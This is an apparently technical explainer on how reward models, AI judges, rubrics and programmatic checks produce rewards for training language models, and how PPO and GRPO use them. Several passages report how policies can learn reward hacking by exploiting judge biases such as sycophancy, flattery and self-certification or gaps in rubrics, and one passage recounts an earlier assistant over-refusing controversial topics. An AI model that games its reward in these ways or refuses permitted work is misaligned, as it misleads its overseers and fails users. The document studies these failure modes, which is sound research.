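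The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If 69% of people choose A over B and 69% choose B over C, it predicts that 83% will choose A over C. But a group's preferences can form a cycle, even when each labeler is consistent. For example, if three equal groups of labelers rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best fit gives all three responses the same score, predicting 50% for every pair. This example shows that cycles are possible but not how common they are. Some training methods, such as identity preference optimisation (IPO), relax the Bradley–Terry assumption.

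Beam's single quality factor suggests that one scale can summarise the judgements of a particular workforce using shared definitions. It does not show whether the same scale can summarise what a varied population of users wants.

A label may also depend on the state of the person who gave it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labelers who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They propose a test of this but do not run it on any preference data. In their illustrative example, if 20% of labels came from people in such a state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, overall preference for that response would rise from 50% to 53%, and the reward model would learn to score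 it 0.12 higher than the alternative. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this bias, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence of psychological strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses. Their most direct prediction is that labelers' preference for validation grows with exposure, and testing it would require companies' internal records. They also plan to audit publicly available models for this style of response to prompts about distress or loneliness. The audit could show whether the style exists, but they acknowledge that a company might have trained for it on purpose.

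### Benchmarks for reward models

The basic test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Because people disagree about which response is better, many benchmarks use pairs in which one response contains a definite error.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These categories cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. The sixth category has questions with several right answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly favouring red over green. The best model in their 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B,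 averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0% for a generative reward model.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style distracts reward models from substance. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and 4.47 to an incorrect statement that it illustrates entanglement. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the incorrect statement raised its score to 4.66.

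The benchmark has three versions of every right and wrong answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In "easy" pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, in "normal" pairs the styles match, and in "hard" pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The table shows scores from a comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
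| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

Guessing scores 50%, so a score of 42.1% on the hard pairs means the model usually scored a wrong answer with better presentation above the correct one. The newer V2 models do much better for their size. The one with 0.6 billion parameters nearly matches the much larger Nemotron model on hard pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter version clearly beats it. But even that version scores more than 20 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones.

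*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to different users' preferences. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each of which makes a different response the right choice. In one item, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of "armed robbery" and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models got 70% of pairs right, but it picked the right response out of four only about 49% of the time. The prompts state what the user wants, so unstated preferences are probably even harder to judge. However, language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the items.

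Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the best model on RMGAP, where it beat the Llama-based model in the same series by about two points on the benchmark's pairs. On RewardBench 2, however, it scored 78.4%, while the Llama-based model scored 84.1%.

### Why higher accuracy need not give a better policy

Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to which reward model will work best for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2.

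A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 did not reliably predict how well it worked in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 raised that average to much the same level, around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different starting model than the policy, did worse and often failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

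Other papers have also found that a reward model's benchmark score can fail to predict the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between the two among top models on the original RewardBench. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two generative reward models with similar benchmark scores. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on other tests while the second collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the size of the reward model was a better predictor of how training would go. A 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer and longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

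Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. The landlord drafts earlier received 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. A reward model that gave them 0.52, 0.50, 0.495 and 0.485 would rank them identically, but the firm message's advantage would fall from 0.4 to 0.02, and training would barely change the policy. Multiplying every score by 20 would solve this if all the model's scores were too close together. It would not help much if the model separated these drafts from gibberish but hardly from one another, because it would also magnify the scores of everything else.

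In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how training is affected by reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over the responses the policy is likely to write. They proved that when this variance is low, the reward rises slowly no matter how accurate the reward model is. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this lower bound tenfold.

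Another experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Collecting human judgements after every run would have been expensive, so the researchers used a strong existing reward model as the "true" preference. They trained five reward models on its choices and made a sixth by compressing the existing model's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but with all scores on a common scale, its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. The policy trained against it improved significantly more slowly than policies trained against less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on some of the inaccurate models even worked better than training on the true preference.

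After one training pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. Because these figures come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues deliberately built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, the negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful. With longer training against an inaccurate reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. In another experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but no matching rise in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

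Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate a weaker model's responses well but give a stronger model's responses nearly identical scores, so no single ranking of reward models can suit every policy. Reflection found a similar pattern while developing Beam. Across 318 runs, a formula based on the spread of rewards within each group of rollouts, measured before training, predicted how much each reward would rise, with a correlation of 0.79. However, the formula predicts only the reward used in training, which may rise without the responses getting better.

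Errors also differ in how much damage they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that a wrong score matters little if the policy almost never writes the response, or if the score is below average and the response isn't one of the best. Some errors even help. If the policy often writes the mediocre sympathetic message and rarely the firm one, an accurate reward for the sympathetic message can keep the policy writing it for a long time, and scoring it too low shifts the policy away from it sooner. The proofs cover a simplified policy with one prompt. In experiments with real language models, a version of accuracy that counted harmful errors more heavily usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation was still weak in some cases, so a trial run with the actual policy remains the safer test.

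## Rewards from AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

Human comparisons are expensive, and developers have to keep collecting them as the policy changes. Language models can judge a pair of responses in seconds, so they now make many of these comparisons. According to Lambert, models first replaced people as the source of pairwise preferences, then became common tools for evaluation, and more recently began to grade responses against rubrics during training.

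### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. For *Constitutional AI* in 2022, the company's researchers wrote principles describing the behavior they wanted instead and had a model apply them.

In the first, supervised stage, a model answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers using a written principle and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the rewrites. Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave a separate feedback model the conversation, the two responses (marked A and B) and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One of the 16 was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

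The label came from the probabilities the feedback model gave to the answers "A" and "B". If these were 0.6 and 0.2, the label was 75% for A and 25% for B. These soft labels worked much better than recording only the winner. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

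They also had the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing a response. This made its judgements more accurate, but the reasoning usually settled on one response, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, and a label of 60% to only 0.41. Without a limit on the labels, the policy learned to give more extreme responses, so they kept the labels between 40% and 60%. The disadvantage is that an obvious choice and a fairly close one can get the same label.

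Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm, at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison also reflected a change in instructions. Crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer responses that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels were collected without that rule. After too much training, the assistant added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and it was much quicker than collecting new labels.

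Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and found that they performed about equally well on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The policy improved on the SFT model it started from even when that same model was the judge. This fits the explanation Swamy and colleagues favour for why reward models work, which is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. Lee and colleagues also found that taking scores directly from a language model during training worked better than training a reward model on AI labels.

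### Using a judge's verdict as the reward

Beam's training for open-ended conversation uses this direct approach. The judge, a generative reward model, scores each rollout by comparing it with an anchor, which is a fixed response to the same prompt.

Before training, Reflection had several models answer each prompt. It went through the models in a fixed order of preference and used the first answer that passed checks for factual accuracy and being up to date as the anchor. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no answer passed. During training, the judge reads the prompt, the anchor and the policy's final answer, and compares the two answers on the same nine attributes that the human annotators used. It returns one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavouring the policy's answer to strongly favouring it, and the training program converts the verdict to a number from 0 to 1.

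If the levels are evenly spaced, four rollouts might receive 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. GRPO, the update algorithm Reflection used, uses the average score of a prompt's rollouts as the expected score. Here that is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25.

The anchor has to be about as good as the policy. If the anchor is weak, nearly every rollout is strongly favoured over it and scores 1, so the advantages vanish. Reflection found that the easiest anchors had this problem from the start of training, and that anchors from mid-sized models had it by the end. A very strong anchor would cause the same problem because nearly every rollout would score at the bottom of the scale.

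Judges also tend to favour a response because of its position in the comparison. Reflection fixed the order for each prompt, so the policy's answer always comes first for some prompts and always second for others. If the policy's answer comes first and the judge rates it one level too high as a result, the four rollouts score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The average rises to 0.75, and the advantages are the same as before. If the order varied within the group, some rollouts would gain a level by luck. The bias doesn't cancel completely when an answer already deserved a 1, because its score can't go any higher.

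*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter method for role-play dialogue. It pairs up the policy's own responses and has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts conflict, it treats the pair as a tie and leaves both responses out of the update. This removes verdicts that depend on position, but it doubles the number of comparisons and discards the close pairs, where the judge is most likely to reverse its verdict.

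Reflection tried two other ways of getting a number from the judge. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates each response without seeing the others. Scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the range, probably because most answers to an ordinary question are acceptable when read alone. The second method used preference logits, the raw values behind the judge's probabilities for each verdict. It gave almost the maximum reward even when responses differed slightly in quality or not at all.

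The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a similar reward for spoken dialogue. A generative reward model compares candidates with reference responses, and its overall preference supplies most of the reward. Rubrics add to the reward where consistency matters, for example in staying faithful to what the user said earlier.

A judge that writes out its reasoning is much slower than a scalar reward model. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, save time by first sampling several quick answers from the judge. The judge reasons at length only if fewer than 80% of those answers agree, and about 58% of the benchmark items did not need this step.

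### Ranking responses instead of scoring them

The problem with preference logits appears to be general. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 human comparisons, and also trained the generative model on the annotators' written reasons. The generative model was much better at picking the better of two responses, but hardly better than the scalar model when its probability for the preferred response was the reward in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues give two explanations for this, that written reasoning pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, as it did in *Constitutional AI*, and that a probability measures the judge's confidence rather than how much better the response is.

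Their alternative, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), uses only the judge's choices. In one version, the responses in a group are compared with each other, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. In the other, each response is compared with a set of anchor responses generated by the reference model, and its reward is proportional to the number it beats. The judge can also vote several times on each pair. If the verdicts form a cycle, an algorithm looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

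The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before it answers, trained with reward models of the same size.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability as reward | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
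| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| The same, with eight votes per pair | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The first three benchmarks test open-ended chat and themselves rely on AI judges, so some of the gain could come from preferences that AI judges share. Shared preferences can't explain the improvement on MATH-500, because its problems have known answers.

Within a group, counting wins only partly preserves the size of the differences between responses, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue. The four drafts to the landlord had scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and a consistent judge would give them three wins, two, one and none. The large gap between the first two drafts becomes the same size as the small gap between the second and third. Four almost identical drafts would get the same win counts if the judge had to rank them, so trivial differences would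 affect training as much as real ones. The average number of wins also never changes, so the reward can't be used to tell whether the policy is improving.

Anchors avoid these problems, since four equally good drafts beat the same anchors and get the same reward. They do not always save computation, although Wang and colleagues present them as the more efficient option for large groups. Comparing 16 responses with 8 anchors takes 128 comparisons, while comparing all 16 with each other takes 120. In their experiments, 8 or 16 anchors brought most of the benefit, and performance levelled off or fell slightly by 256 anchors.

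### Rubrics

Beam's nine attributes are the same for every prompt. A rubric can also be specific to one request, in which case a judge answers a list of narrow questions about the response. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · cₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ

Here cₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is.

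*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts criteria into four types: essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfalls to avoid (0.9). The table applies these weights to a possible rubric for the message to the landlord, assuming that the draft with the invented law also mentions the earlier failures and asks for a repair date.

| Criterion | Weight | Firm message | Same, after sympathy | General advice | Invented law |
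|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a message ready to send | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asks for a repair date | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions that this is the third failure | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests times for a visit | 0.3 | No | No | No | No |
| Avoids inventing laws | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Partial credit** | | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| **All or nothing** (without the optional criterion) | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

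With partial credit, the average reward is 0.69, the same as the reward for the draft with the invented law. That draft's advantage is therefore zero, so training does not discourage it. With all-or-nothing scoring, the average is 0.5 and the draft's advantage is −0.5.

For Beam's long rubrics, Reflection found that all-or-nothing scoring also worked better than mixing it with partial credit. Partial credit is more useful when the policy is weak and rarely meets every criterion. A developer could keep partial credit but set the reward to zero for a few serious faults, such as inventing a law.

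Under both methods, the first two drafts get the same reward because no criterion covers the second draft's two sentences of sympathy for the user. Adding a criterion requiring only the message, with a weight of 0.7, would lower the second draft's partial credit to 0.78 and leave the first at 0.93.

#### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Reflection bought the rubrics for Beam's many-constraint instructions from data companies. Writing a separate rubric for every training prompt is a lot of work, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them, usually with a reference answer to draw on. They made rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric.

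They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, relative to training with a judge that simply rated responses from 1 to 10. HealthBench grades by rubric, so it favours models trained that way. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that training on rubrics helps in general.

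Another experiment used HealthBench prompts for both training and testing, which made it possible to compare rubrics by physicians with rubrics by models:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

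Most of the improvement over plain ratings comes from showing the judge a reference answer. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer were only 0.3 points better than ratings that used one, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even this weakest rubric method as significantly better. Models that saw a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, worked less well than criteria written for the prompt.

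The weights mattered less than the choice of criteria. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls did not help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The best results overall came from giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, instead of adding up its answers for each criterion. Using a single rating avoids the need to choose numerical weights, but it hides how much each criterion contributed.

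### Checks by a program

The landlord request also had a limit of 100 words, which a program can check better than a judge. For Beam, Reflection used a pipeline to generate written constraints, each paired with a Python function that tests for it. The constraints covered length, format, required or forbidden words, capitalisation and the order of items. Reflection attached them to real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The constraint was in the developer's instructions in 70% of cases and in the user's message in the rest. Reflection also removed faulty checks, constraints that made no sense for the request, and tasks that the starting policy already found trivial.

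In these tasks, Beam's responses had to satisfy a judge as well as the program. Each check catches failures that the other can miss. A one-word reply meets the 100-word limit but is no use to the tenant. A judge would reject that reply but might accept a good 104-word message, because models are often bad at checking whether a response follows precise instructions.

Programs can also check facts if the developer builds the question from data. Reflection found that judges became less reliable as the input grew longer, which is a problem for questions about many documents. It therefore started with a database, ran a query to get the answer, and wrote the relevant facts into documents along with irrelevant ones. The policy has to find and combine the relevant facts, and a simple rule compares its answer with the query result. For open-ended requests about documents, where no query gives the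 answer, Reflection used two judges. One checked that the response dealt with every part of the request, and the other checked that the documents supported every claim.

Checking programs can also be wrong. Reflection removed any of Beam's tool-use tasks whose checker required something the instructions never mentioned. When a task had a reference solution, Reflection confirmed that the solution scored 1 and that doing nothing scored 0.

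### Choosing between them

A reward model trained on comparisons can learn to reward qualities that nobody has put into words, such as a tactful tone. But its output is a single number, so when the policy develops a strange habit, developers have to guess why that habit scores well. Correcting it usually takes new comparisons or an extra penalty.

A rubric is easy to read and edit, but it leaves out whatever its writer overlooked and repeats the writer's mistakes. One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample prompts asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word appears to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers", but the model that wrote the rubric made explaining it an important criterion. A response could lose marks for pointing out the error.

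Reflection used two judges to look for gaps of this kind in Beam's professional tasks, such as preparing a business document. One checked the result against the rubric, and the other independently decided whether it achieved the task's purpose. If they disagreed, the rubric probably had a gap that the policy could exploit.

Rubrics still need a judge to apply them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

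judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The biases it lists include sycophancy, a preference for long answers, and self-certification (giving credit to a response for claiming to be good). Voting several times reduces noise but not bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. A bias that affects all the rollouts for a prompt equally does little harm in GRPO, as with the order of the answers in Beam's comparisons. A bias that depends on the response itself, such as a preference for flattery, changes the advantages and makes flattering responses more likely. Over thousands of prompts, this can produce a policy that exploits the judge.

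Human labelers have shared preferences, including the liking for copied sentences that misled Ziegler and colleagues. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it repeats the common description of human feedback as noisy but relatively unbiased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. But a company's labelers are at least different people, while a single judge model may score every rollout in a run, which is a good reason to keep checking the judge against fresh human labels, as Reflection did.

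The best choice therefore depends on the request. Programs should check whatever they can check exactly, rubrics suit requests with several definite requirements, and comparisons suit casual conversation, where a list of requirements would miss most of what makes a reply good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also help when the answer is checkable, by penalising a mathematical solution that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning.

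### Rewards with visible weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tried to combine the readability of a rubric with the coverage of a general reward model. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long description of how the model should behave, into 329 criteria. Each criterion describes one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate criteria, because the best score on a single harshness scale would be somewhere in the middle.

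A judge cannot recognise some behaviours from a single response. For example, a model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer without knowing the user's opinion. For sycophancy and discrimination, the judge therefore also reads responses to altered versions of the prompt, such as one without the user's opinion, and scores how much the substance changes.

Most of the 329 behaviours rarely came up in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of them. They had a model rank candidate responses according to the constitution, then fitted the weights that best reproduced its rankings. The reward is the weighted sum of the 89 behaviour scores, so a developer can see which behaviours raise it.

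With rankings from Google's Gemma 3 12B, the fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was close to zero with rankings from Qwen3 14B and negative with rankings from GPT-OSS 20B. In an ordinary reward model, the preference for sycophancy would have been hidden among billions of parameters. Here Gaebler and colleagues could change the weight to a penalty, and all three models became less sensitive to whether the user said they liked or disliked a piece of work.

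Other weights also acted as fairly separate controls. Increasing the reward for conservative arguments and reducing the reward for liberal ones made the models' answers more conservative, including on topics absent from training, with little effect on how harmful they were. Raising the weight on helpfulness made responses more helpful but also more harmful. A developer can adjust this weight to choose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which is hard to specify by telling a model to be both. The controls still overlapped, since a higher weight on helpfulness also made some models' answers more liberal.

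The limits of a rubric can be an advantage. In another test, Gaebler and colleagues changed some preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also applied it to film recommendations, while policies trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so the reward could not directly represent the stereotype. It could still have learned some of it through other items that correlated with stereotypical answers.

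In these experiments, Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response from a fixed set for each prompt, rather than using reinforcement learning. A policy trained with reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses, so it has far more chances to produce ones that score well on an item without showing the behaviour the item describes. It could also change in ways that none of the 89 items measure.

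## How scores change the model: PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation

An update algorithm turns rewards into changes to the model's weights. PPO and GRPO, the two most common in this kind of training, both refine a rule called the policy gradient. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without sampling any responses.

### The policy gradient

For a single prompt, the policy's average reward is Σ π(y) · r(y), summed over all possible responses. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient of this average is Σ ∇π(y) · r(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), the gradient is also

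E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

This is an average over the policy's own responses, so a training program can estimate it by sampling a few of them. The program doesn't need to differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from a word counter, a person's verdict or a neural network.

In practice, algorithms use the advantage in place of the reward:

change in weights ∝ E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π(y | x) makes the response more likely. The algorithm moves them in that direction in proportion to the response's advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative.

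The advantage is the reward minus an expected score, or baseline. Subtracting a baseline b makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its average. The average stays the same because the subtracted term, b · Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y), is b times the gradient of Σ π(y), which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1.

Suppose a policy chooses between two replies with equal probability, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. Without a baseline, sampling the better reply pushes its log-odds up by 0.50, and sampling the worse one pushes them down by 0.45. The average push is 0.025 in the right direction, but half of all samples move the policy the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 0.95 from each reward gives advantages of 0.05 and −0.05, so either sample pushes the better reply's log-odds up by 0.025.

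### PPO: a learned baseline and limited steps

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a value model. This second network predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. It trains alongside the policy, usually by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

Because the value model makes a prediction at every token, PPO can give different parts of a response different advantages. In the landlord example, the value model might predict a reward of 0.6 until the draft cites an invented law, then 0.3. As *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes, PPO uses generalised advantage estimation, which gives most weight to changes in the prediction soon after each token. The words that introduced the law therefore receive most of the penalty. This works only if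 the value model has learned to predict a lower reward when a response invents a law.

Rollouts are slow to generate, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch, typically two to four according to Lambert. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when it was sampled. For each token, it maximises

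min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | ρ · A | Clipped ρ · A | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | No further push |
| +0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Pushed up |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.24 | No further push |
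| −0.3 | 1.3 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.39 | Pushed down |

When the minimum is the clipped value, the gradient is zero, so clipping stops a change that has already gone far enough. It never prevents the algorithm from undoing a change in the wrong direction. If a developer takes only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

PPO's main drawback is the memory it needs. A typical run keeps four models in memory: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. The policy and value model need far more memory than the two frozen models, because training also stores a gradient and running averages for each of their weights. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also describes PPO as sensitive to its settings. For example, Lambert writes that the choice of starting weights for the value model can greatly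 affect the result.

### GRPO: a group of responses as the baseline

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, does not use a value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

Suppose a judge gives four responses rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5625.

| Reward | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
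|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.31 | −1.15 |
| 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| 1.00 | +0.44 | +1.61 |

The last column shows the advantages in the original version of GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.27. The two middling responses become slightly less likely, even if they are acceptable, because the group contains a better one.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't single out the words that introduced an invented law. It relies on comparing many responses with and without such words, which is harder in long conversations. The average score of a small group is also a rough estimate of the expected score. Lambert notes that developers usually sample far more responses per prompt for GRPO than for PPO.

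#### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the rewards' scale. If a reward model compressed all its scores into a tenth of the range, the advantages would be the same, so the compressed scores described earlier would no longer slow training.

But dividing by the standard deviation enlarges trivial differences. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages of −0.58 for the first three responses and +1.73 for the last, the same advantages that rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give. Even if the 0.01 difference is just noise in the judge's scores, the policy learns from it as strongly as from the difference between a right answer and three wrong ones.

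With right-or-wrong rewards, division also changes how much each prompt affects the policy. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) point out in *G3PO* that the advantage of a lone correct response grows with group size. One success among 16 responses has an advantage of 3.9 with division and 0.94 without it. Averaged over the group, that prompt changes the policy about half as much as one with eight successes, compared with about a quarter as much without division.

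Some developers leave out the division by the spread in scores, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, to avoid favouring prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Lambert warns that this also reduces the weight of hard problems with a single success, which may be among the most useful. The case for leaving it out seems stronger in open-ended conversation, where a small spread often means only that the responses are about equally good.

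#### Groups with equal rewards

When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them and the computation used to generate them is wasted. This is true whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

This is common. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had to skip roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch because the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. Cao and colleagues likewise cannot use a role-play prompt when every comparison between its responses is a tie.

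Developers can reduce the waste by choosing prompts in advance. For the factual questions in Beam's training, Reflection sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions whose responses all earned the same reward. It sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. In the low-reward bands, it also required at least one response that declined to answer, so that declining could be compared with answering wrongly.

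#### Smaller choices in the formula

The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token in a 100-word answer therefore gets twice the weight of a token in a 200-word answer with the same advantage. A long bad answer then loses less probability per token than a short one, which can make wrong answers grow longer. Lanchantin and colleagues found averaging within each response less stable and left it out.

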